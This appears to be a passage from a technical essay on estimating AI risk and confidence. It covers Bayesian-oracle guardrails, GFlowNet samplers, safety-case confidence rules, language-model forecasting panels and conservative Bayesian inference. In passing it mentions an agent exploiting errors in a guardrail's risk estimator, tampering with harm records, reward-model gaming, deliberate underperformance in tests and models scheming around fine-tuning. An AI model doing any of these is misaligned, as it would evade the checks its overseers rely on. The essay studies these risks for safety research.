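In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors to find out what the posterior of a realistic network looks like. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they ran three chains and kept 240 draws from each. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

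The chains' predictions agreed much better than their weights did. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on a set of film reviews. R-hat was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions of weights. That can be harmless, because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

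Agreement about predictions is weaker evidence for P_safe, which depends on the worst input in a region. Izmailov and colleagues compared the chains on test examples, but two chains could agree on all of these examples and still give different probabilities that some nearby input causes an error. Using the draws for certification would also weaken the proof. According to the 2020 paper on probabilistic safety, the probability inside the boxes would then have to be estimated by sampling, whereas a factorised Gaussian has an exact formula for it.

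Izmailov and colleagues used the chains as a reference for methods that need less computation. The table gives the share of images on which each method had the same top prediction as the reference, and the average total variation distance between the method's predicted probabilities and those of the reference.

| Method | Same top prediction | Distance | Same top prediction, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
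|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, compared with the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 71.0% |

Of the approximate Bayesian methods, the mean-field fit matched the posterior least closely, yet it and the ensemble had the best-calibrated predictions on ordinary images. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore poor evidence that a fit is close to the posterior. A more accurate posterior also doesn't guarantee a safer network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the lowest accuracy in the table on the corrupted images, which suggests a problem with the model or its prior.

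The reference is itself uncertain. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions as a whole, but acknowledge that regions their chains never found could contain most of the posterior. The R-hat limit of 1.1 is also the older, looser one.

### Cautious bounds on harm

A posterior can also cover theories about the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI agent is considering and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Each theory is a complete probabilistic model of the observations, together with a probability of harm for each possible action. Averaging the harm probabilities over the posterior can greatly underestimate the risk if the true theory has low posterior probability, so they look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

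Their first rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. They proved that after enough observations, the harm probability this theory predicts is at least as high as the true harm probability. The proof requires independent observations from a fixed source and a countable set of distinct theories that includes the true one with a nonzero prior. Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so a user cannot tell when the bound begins to hold.

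A second result drops the assumption of independence. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory and δ an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δπ, however long the system runs. The user chooses a number α below δπ and ranks the theories by posterior probability. The cautious set contains every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. That combined probability cannot exceed 1, so the true theory stays in the set, and the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability. The user does not know π, so has to choose α low enough to cover any theory worth taking seriously.

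A simpler but looser bound divides the largest product from the first rule by δπ. With δ = 5% and π = 1%, this multiplies that product by 2,000, and the bound usually exceeds 1.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an artificial problem with ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The rewards depended on an unknown list of ten binary numbers, which gave 1,024 possible theories. To guarantee the bound with 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 50%. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, so the experiment tested the bounds without the approximation error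 that a realistic system would add.

### Leaving out a theory with 2% of the posterior

For a realistic system, Bengio and colleagues expect to replace the exact posterior with a learned approximation. A small example shows how sensitive the bounds are to that step. Three theories assess a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
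| B | 28% | 0.5% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

An approximation that omits C but is otherwise exact gives A 71.4% and B 28.6%. This example uses α = 0.01 and δπ = 0.02 (for example, if δ = 10% and π = 20%).

| Estimate of the risk | Exact posterior | C omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| Theory with the largest product | 90% | 0.5% |
| Highest in the cautious set | 90% | 0.5% |
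| Largest product divided by δπ | 90% | 7.1% |

If the limit is 1%, every estimate blocks the action when computed from the exact posterior. When C is missing, the first three estimates would allow it. The last still blocks it, but only because it multiplies every product by 50, so it would also block an action with a risk of 0.1% under all three theories.

The approximation is excellent by the usual measures. Its total variation distance from the exact posterior is 0.02, and KL(q‖p) is 0.02 nats. An average over theories can therefore change by at most 0.02, but the largest value in the cautious set falls by a factor of 180. Lowering α does not help, because it can only admit theories that the approximation includes. The approximation gives C zero probability, so if C is the true theory, the guarantee's assumption fails.

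Approximate inference can lose a theory especially easily when another theory fits the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays constant. An exact cautious set with a small enough α keeps both, but an approximation that settles on one mode may keep only the second and then predict no harm from tampering with the record.

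### Generative flow networks

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to sample theories quickly from the posterior. Some of the work they cite uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by adding one causal link at a time to a theory. Each finished object x has a reward R(x), and the network is trained to produce x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards over all finished objects. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, these probabilities are the posterior and Z is its normalising constant.

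The method treats probability as a flow that starts at an empty object and divides at each choice. In the two-pump system, the rewards of the four states add up to 0.981. A flow of 0.006 should go to "main pump failed", so the network should take that branch with probability 0.006/0.981, or 0.61%. Of that 0.006, 0.001 should go to "backup failed", a probability of 1/6. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the correct 0.10% for a double failure.

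One common training objective, trajectory balance, compares two quantities for each complete path:

Ẑ × (product of forward probabilities) and R(x) × (product of backward probabilities).

Here Ẑ is a learned estimate of Z, and a backward probability is the chance that a given partial object came immediately before the current one. The loss is half the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. If the loss is zero on every path, the network samples exactly from the target distribution.

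Training measures the loss only on the paths it visits, and the network's own choices often determine those paths. Suppose the network chooses "main pump failed" once in a million times, its other choices are correct, and Ẑ = 0.975. The average loss on its own samples is then 0.00004, even though its probability of a main pump failure is 6,000 times too low. The average loss would be 19 if all four paths were weighted equally.

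### When a small loss is informative

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out how much a small loss shows. If p is the network's distribution, r the target and L the average loss, then

KL(p‖r) + KL(r‖p) ≤ c √(2KL_cov), where KL_cov = C × L.

The factor c is at most 2 for trajectory balance. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all paths, of the share of the disagreement on a path to how often training visits that path. In the pump example C is about 500,000. If training never visits a path on which the network and the target disagree, C is infinite and the bound is useless. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* also proves that the quantity that trajectory balance minimises is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the target. These results support the method in general, but in the pump example the left-hand side of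 Hu and colleagues' bound is only 0.05, despite the 6,000-fold error.

Poor coverage can arise even in simple problems. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes a chain of states with a high reward at the far end. If the network continues at each step with probability one half, it reaches the end of a 30-step chain about once in a billion attempts. A network trained only on its own samples would take too long to find the reward, so the paper adds a second network that explores where the first one's loss is high.

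The loss may also fail to measure whether the network samples from the right distribution. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied two GFlowNet variants that add an intermediate signal at each step. If the training code does not force the flow into each finished object x to equal its reward R(x), the loss can be zero on every path while the network samples in proportion to R(x) times an arbitrary learned factor. They have reason to believe that some published experiments omitted this constraint.

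The usual evaluation did not detect the error. One popular measure compares the average reward of the samples with the average under the target, and caps the score at 100%. The incorrect variants that da Silva and colleagues tested scored 100% on each of three tasks, while a standard GFlowNet that had learned the target well scored between 81% and 97%. The incorrect variants oversampled objects with high rewards, which cannot lower this score. If the target were a posterior over theories, they would sample the most probable theories too often and less probable ones too rarely.

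The network's architecture can also prevent it from learning the correct distribution. Da Silva and colleagues built examples with two possible final graphs, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. A standard graph neural network could not distinguish the actions leading to them, so it chose each half the time, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) likewise reports networks that converged with an average reward below the target, even after long training.

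Da Silva and colleagues propose a more direct test. It takes random subsets of finished objects and compares the network's relative probabilities within each subset with the relative rewards. On two tasks, the result had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true total variation distance, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. The result is, in principle, zero only if the whole distribution is correct, but in practice the subsets come from batches of sampled paths, so a theory that the sampling policy almost never reaches is unlikely to appear in any of them.

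### What remains open

Bengio and colleagues say that their bounds can in principle be estimated with enough computation, but that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest combining learned samplers with Markov chain Monte Carlo, and searching for pessimistic theories by sampling at a low temperature. The last open problem they list is approximation error, specifically how to correct conservatively for a learned estimator's mistakes. The theory of GFlowNets has advanced since then, but in October 2026 Hu and colleagues still listed adequate coverage among the conditions that need checking in practice, particularly with neural networks.

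Bengio and colleagues also ask how to prevent the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimator. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow may favour harmful actions whose harm only a theory missing from the approximate posterior would predict. Language models similarly learn to produce responses that their reward models overrate.

One partial safeguard does not depend on the sampler. Anyone who thinks of a dangerous theory can multiply its prior by its likelihood and compare the product with those of the theories already found. This does not require the normalising constant. In the example, the comparison would show that C is one thirty-fifth as probable as A and belongs in the cautious set. The safeguard covers only theories that someone has proposed.

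## Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to Britain in the 1970s, where a government committee had found that prescribing specific safety measures encouraged compliance without thought. Offshore oil and railway operators later adopted it, and AI developers are now considering it.

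A safety case may combine dozens of uncertain test results, forecasts and assumptions. Whoever decides on deployment needs to know how much confidence the whole argument deserves, and several methods calculate this from probabilities for the parts. The arithmetic is usually simple, and the errors come from the probabilities experts supply and from assumptions about how the parts depend on each other.

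### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case about cyber misuse. Its top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This is an "inability" argument, which relies on the system being unable to cause the harm, with or without safeguards. Nobody can test a system's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so the case also claims that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

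- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each subclaim rests on evidence. The evidence for the third is a successful test of the shutdown procedure. A side-claim states what must be true for the evidence to support the subclaim, here that the test resembled real conditions. A defeater is a specific reason for doubt, such as evidence that managers under pressure to keep the system running would not follow the procedure.

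Barrett and colleagues used a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound. They then search for defeaters, and either resolve each one or accept it as a minor residual risk. They calculate probabilities only after completing both steps.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose a claim C is true exactly when all of its subclaims S₁, …, Sₙ are true, counting any side-claim as one more subclaim. If the subclaims are independent, the probability of C is their product:

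P(C) = P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ).

The second rule adds up doubts, where the doubt about a claim is one minus its probability. C is false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(S₁)) + (1 − P(S₂)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ)).

Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this bound, but the derivation does not use it. The two sides are equal when no two subclaims can be false together, and any overlap only makes the left side smaller.

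To illustrate both rules, Barrett and colleagues chose these values:

| Subclaim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Another side-claim, that the three activities follow each other without delay, has a probability of 0.8. Multiplying all the probabilities gives 0.17, reported as 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the second rule guarantees only that confidence is at least zero.

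Barrett and colleagues then asked how probable each component must be for the overall figure to reach 95%. If all seven components are equally well supported, each needs a probability of about 99.3% under either rule. The two rules differ by less than 0.02 percentage points, so the difficulty comes from the number of components. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. They doubt that anyone could justify probabilities this high for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would shut a system down.

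They also point out that the method can give a more thorough case a lower result, because every extra claim with any doubt lowers it. The subclaims are unlikely to be independent, since one budget and one team may support all three activities. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, which makes the results more subjective. Accepting a residual doubt about monitoring also requires an estimate of the harm that an undetected attack would do, which nobody can provide for a novel attack they can't foresee.

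In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, but they defend the product in this example because each subclaim already assumes that the previous step succeeded. For instance, the developer has five days *after detection* to update the safety case. Multiplying such conditional probabilities gives the exact answer by the chain rule, without assuming independence.

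### When arguments share an assumption

Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence in a claim might improve if several different arguments supported it, each sufficient on its own. But assuming that these arguments are independent can produce far too much confidence.

Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. Now suppose both assume that the AI system did not deliberately underperform in its tests, and that this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, both arguments fail. If it is true, each fails with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, independently of the other. The chance that both fail is therefore

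0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² = 5.3%.

The next table compares this with an argument in which both parts must hold.

| Relation between the two doubts | Doubt if both arguments must hold | Doubt if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never true together | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Shared assumption with 5% doubt | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| Always true together | 10% | 10% |

The shared assumption changes the doubt by 4.3 percentage points in both columns. When both arguments must hold, the product rule overstates the doubt by less than a third, which errs on the side of caution, but when either is enough, it understates the doubt by a factor of five. This understatement grows with the number of arguments. Ten independent arguments would leave a doubt of one in 10 billion, but if all ten share the assumption, the doubt stays just above 5%. Correlated errors similarly limit the effective number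 of judges in a group of reward models.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method multiplies doubts when subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of its source gives 90%, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% confidence by their confidence that the two methods are diverse. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The rule is too harsh because it treats a failure of diversity as if it made both methods worthless. When the overlap is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a safer bound, the higher of the two confidences.

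The rule used to combine confidence in subclaims can affect the result more than the probabilities themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The sum of doubts gives 0.55, the product gives 0.61, the average gives 0.85 and the product of doubts gives 0.997. The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, depending on how the analyst thinks the subclaims are related.

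Analysts can also examine the overlap between two pieces of evidence directly. Barrett and colleagues give the factor by which a second piece, E₂, raises confidence in a claim C that already has the support of E₁:

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

If the first piece already makes the second almost certain, the factor is close to 1 and the second adds almost nothing. For example, a developer might watch for new attacks in both criminal chat groups and reports from company security teams. The second source helps only to the extent that it would catch attacks the first misses.

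### Bayesian networks and their inputs

Ignoring a shared assumption resembles the double counting in loopy belief propagation, because both treat two lines of support as separate when they partly come from the same source. But multiplying doubts is a single step with no iteration, so nothing converges and more computation would not change the answer. The mistake is in the model rather than the algorithm, as it is when someone overlooks the two pumps' shared power supply.

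A Bayesian network can include the missing dependence. The example above needs one node for the shared assumption, one for each argument and one for the conclusion. Summing over all combinations of their states gives the correct 5.3%. However, the four nodes form a loop, so belief propagation would combine the two arguments as if they were independent and converge to 1% within a few rounds.

With exact inference, the remaining weakness is the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a network for software testing that includes the specification, the software, the test results and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. They report a 33.07% chance that faulty software passes its tests, but the probabilities in their tables give about 14%. The published figure follows if faulty software passes 86% of the time when the oracle is bad, but their table has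 30%. Exact inference does not detect such a discrepancy. Bloomfield and Rushby call their inputs unrealistic and value these networks mainly for exploring how a conclusion changes when an input does.

Bayesian networks are also used to model the wider risks from AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare a proposal that uses them to set risk thresholds with one that estimates risk scenario by scenario in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They identify two obstacles to larger networks, the computational complexity of inference and the number of probabilities required, and add that experts struggle to provide well-calibrated values. They also list how to validate risk models as an open question. If a network is too large for exact inference, an interval based only on the range of expert opinion omits the approximation error, however many experts took part.

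### Panels of language models

Many probabilities in a safety case are judgments about things that nobody can measure. The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, collects such judgments in rounds. Experts give estimates separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates until they converge. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models:

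1. Assign 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini.
2. Ask each copy for the probability of an event, using a sampling temperature of 1.5 to make the answers more varied.
3. Stop if the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points. Otherwise, show every copy a summary and ask again, for up to five rounds.
4. Take a weighted average that gives more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

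They tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had appeared after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. Calibration alone is a weak test, though, because a panel that gave every question the overall frequency of "yes" answers would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between questions.

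Barrett and colleagues also found that the panel was more often wrong when its members disagreed more, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053). Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning, but agreement is harder to interpret because all 50 experts are the same model. If its training data gives a misleading picture of how companies behave in a crisis, every expert will draw on that picture. Showing the experts a summary of each other's answers can bring those answers closer together without adding new information about the question.

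The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case was valid. It gave 19% to models scheming to get around fine-tuning and between 62% and 73% to each of the other seven. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues present as a sign of consistency. But the seven defeaters describe different problems, from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. They may happen to be about equally likely, or the model may give a number in this range to any plausible concern. Repeating the procedure cannot distinguish between these explanations because, as Graydon and Holloway note, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

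*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such panels can be accurate. Panels of five simulated experts saw the success rates of various AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks, with one rate withheld, and estimated the missing rate. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 or higher. Much of this accuracy disappeared when the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, so the panels were using real knowledge about them.

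The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The range each expert considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also measured what feedback does to disagreement, using questions from an earlier study of how AI might help ransomware attackers:

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After feedback |
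|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same language model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different language models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

After feedback, the roles within a panel almost agreed, but the two models remained nearly as far apart as before. The final spread within one panel was about a ninth of the difference between the models, so an analyst who used that spread to measure uncertainty would miss most of the effect of changing the model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

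Even different models can share an error. One question in the ransomware study asked how much victims pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. Both panels therefore gave estimates below the baseline they were supposed to adjust. Comparing the panels with human experts revealed a gap between their estimates, and the models' written reasoning showed the cause. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, most of the gap disappeared. Human panels are not a fully reliable benchmark either. In another study they reproduced, two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of the groups.

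The cost of consulting human experts will encourage the use of simulated panels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both human and simulated experts. It explains that a risk model often has tens of parameters, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI capability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious way to use expert judgment. Bayesian inference about a failure rate normally requires a complete prior distribution, and assessors seldom know enough to specify one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests show few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up. The conservative method requires only what the assessor can justify.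 It considers every prior that fits this partial knowledge and reports the result from the least favourable one, as described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses and has no view about the remaining 10%. The safety case needs a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, and the system has passed n independent tests without a failure. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, where a clean record is least likely among the good rates. It puts the 10% just above one in 1,000, where a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable rates. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the claim is then at least

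0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

After 1,000 tests without a failure, this confidence is 95.7%. An assessor who instead spread the 10% evenly over all failure rates above one in 10,000 would report 99.995% confidence. That prior fits the assessor's knowledge equally well, but it makes the doubt almost 1,000 times smaller because it assumes that a bad system would probably be bad enough to fail during testing.

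The method can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In this example, 830 tests without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 under the usual limit for a failure-free record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that conservative inference could make testing autonomous vehicles feasible, provided that assessors are already fairly confident in the vehicle's reliability.

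That condition is the method's main weakness as an answer to overconfidence. The result is conservative only given the 90% figure, which is itself a judgment. If 50% were the right figure, the guaranteed confidence after 1,000 tests would be 71%.

The formula also assumes that tests are independent and resemble real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax the independence assumption by adding another unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues address the limited evidence available before deployment. In their approach, "confidence bootstrapping", a developer begins with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation raises the conservative bound. The small initial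 deployment limits the harm a wrong prior can do.

### Testing the methods against known answers

Graydon and Holloway asked whether any method for calculating confidence in an argument produces trustworthy numbers. They reviewed twelve proposed methods in a 2016 NASA report, which they also published as a journal article in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Most had only a single example with a plausible result as support. Two had been tested with people, one in an experiment with 31 students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts.

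Graydon and Holloway then changed the published examples slightly and found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. In a safety argument covering 21 hazards, they replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that it was probably still present. The calculated support for the claim that the system was safe fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the support fell to 0.08. In another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

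Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would never calculate a probability for such arguments, because reviewers would already have rejected them as unsound. This answers the extreme cases, but the result then depends on how much doubt reviewers tolerate at the first stage. Barrett and colleagues' example included a subclaim with a probability of only 0.6, and they note that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to its users.

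The averaging rule in the new method also has a weakness that Graydon and Holloway identified in older methods. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this split contrived, since each smaller subclaim would normally have less evidence behind it. They interpret the average as the share of concerns that the argument has dealt with. A decision-maker could easily misread it as the probability that all the subclaims are true, which cannot exceed 50% with or without the split.

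Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues still found assigning numbers useful because it exposed weak points in the argument.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests that could settle whether calculated confidence is reliable. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results, and systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. Only the last test compares calculated confidence with real outcomes, and it is the hardest to run because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.
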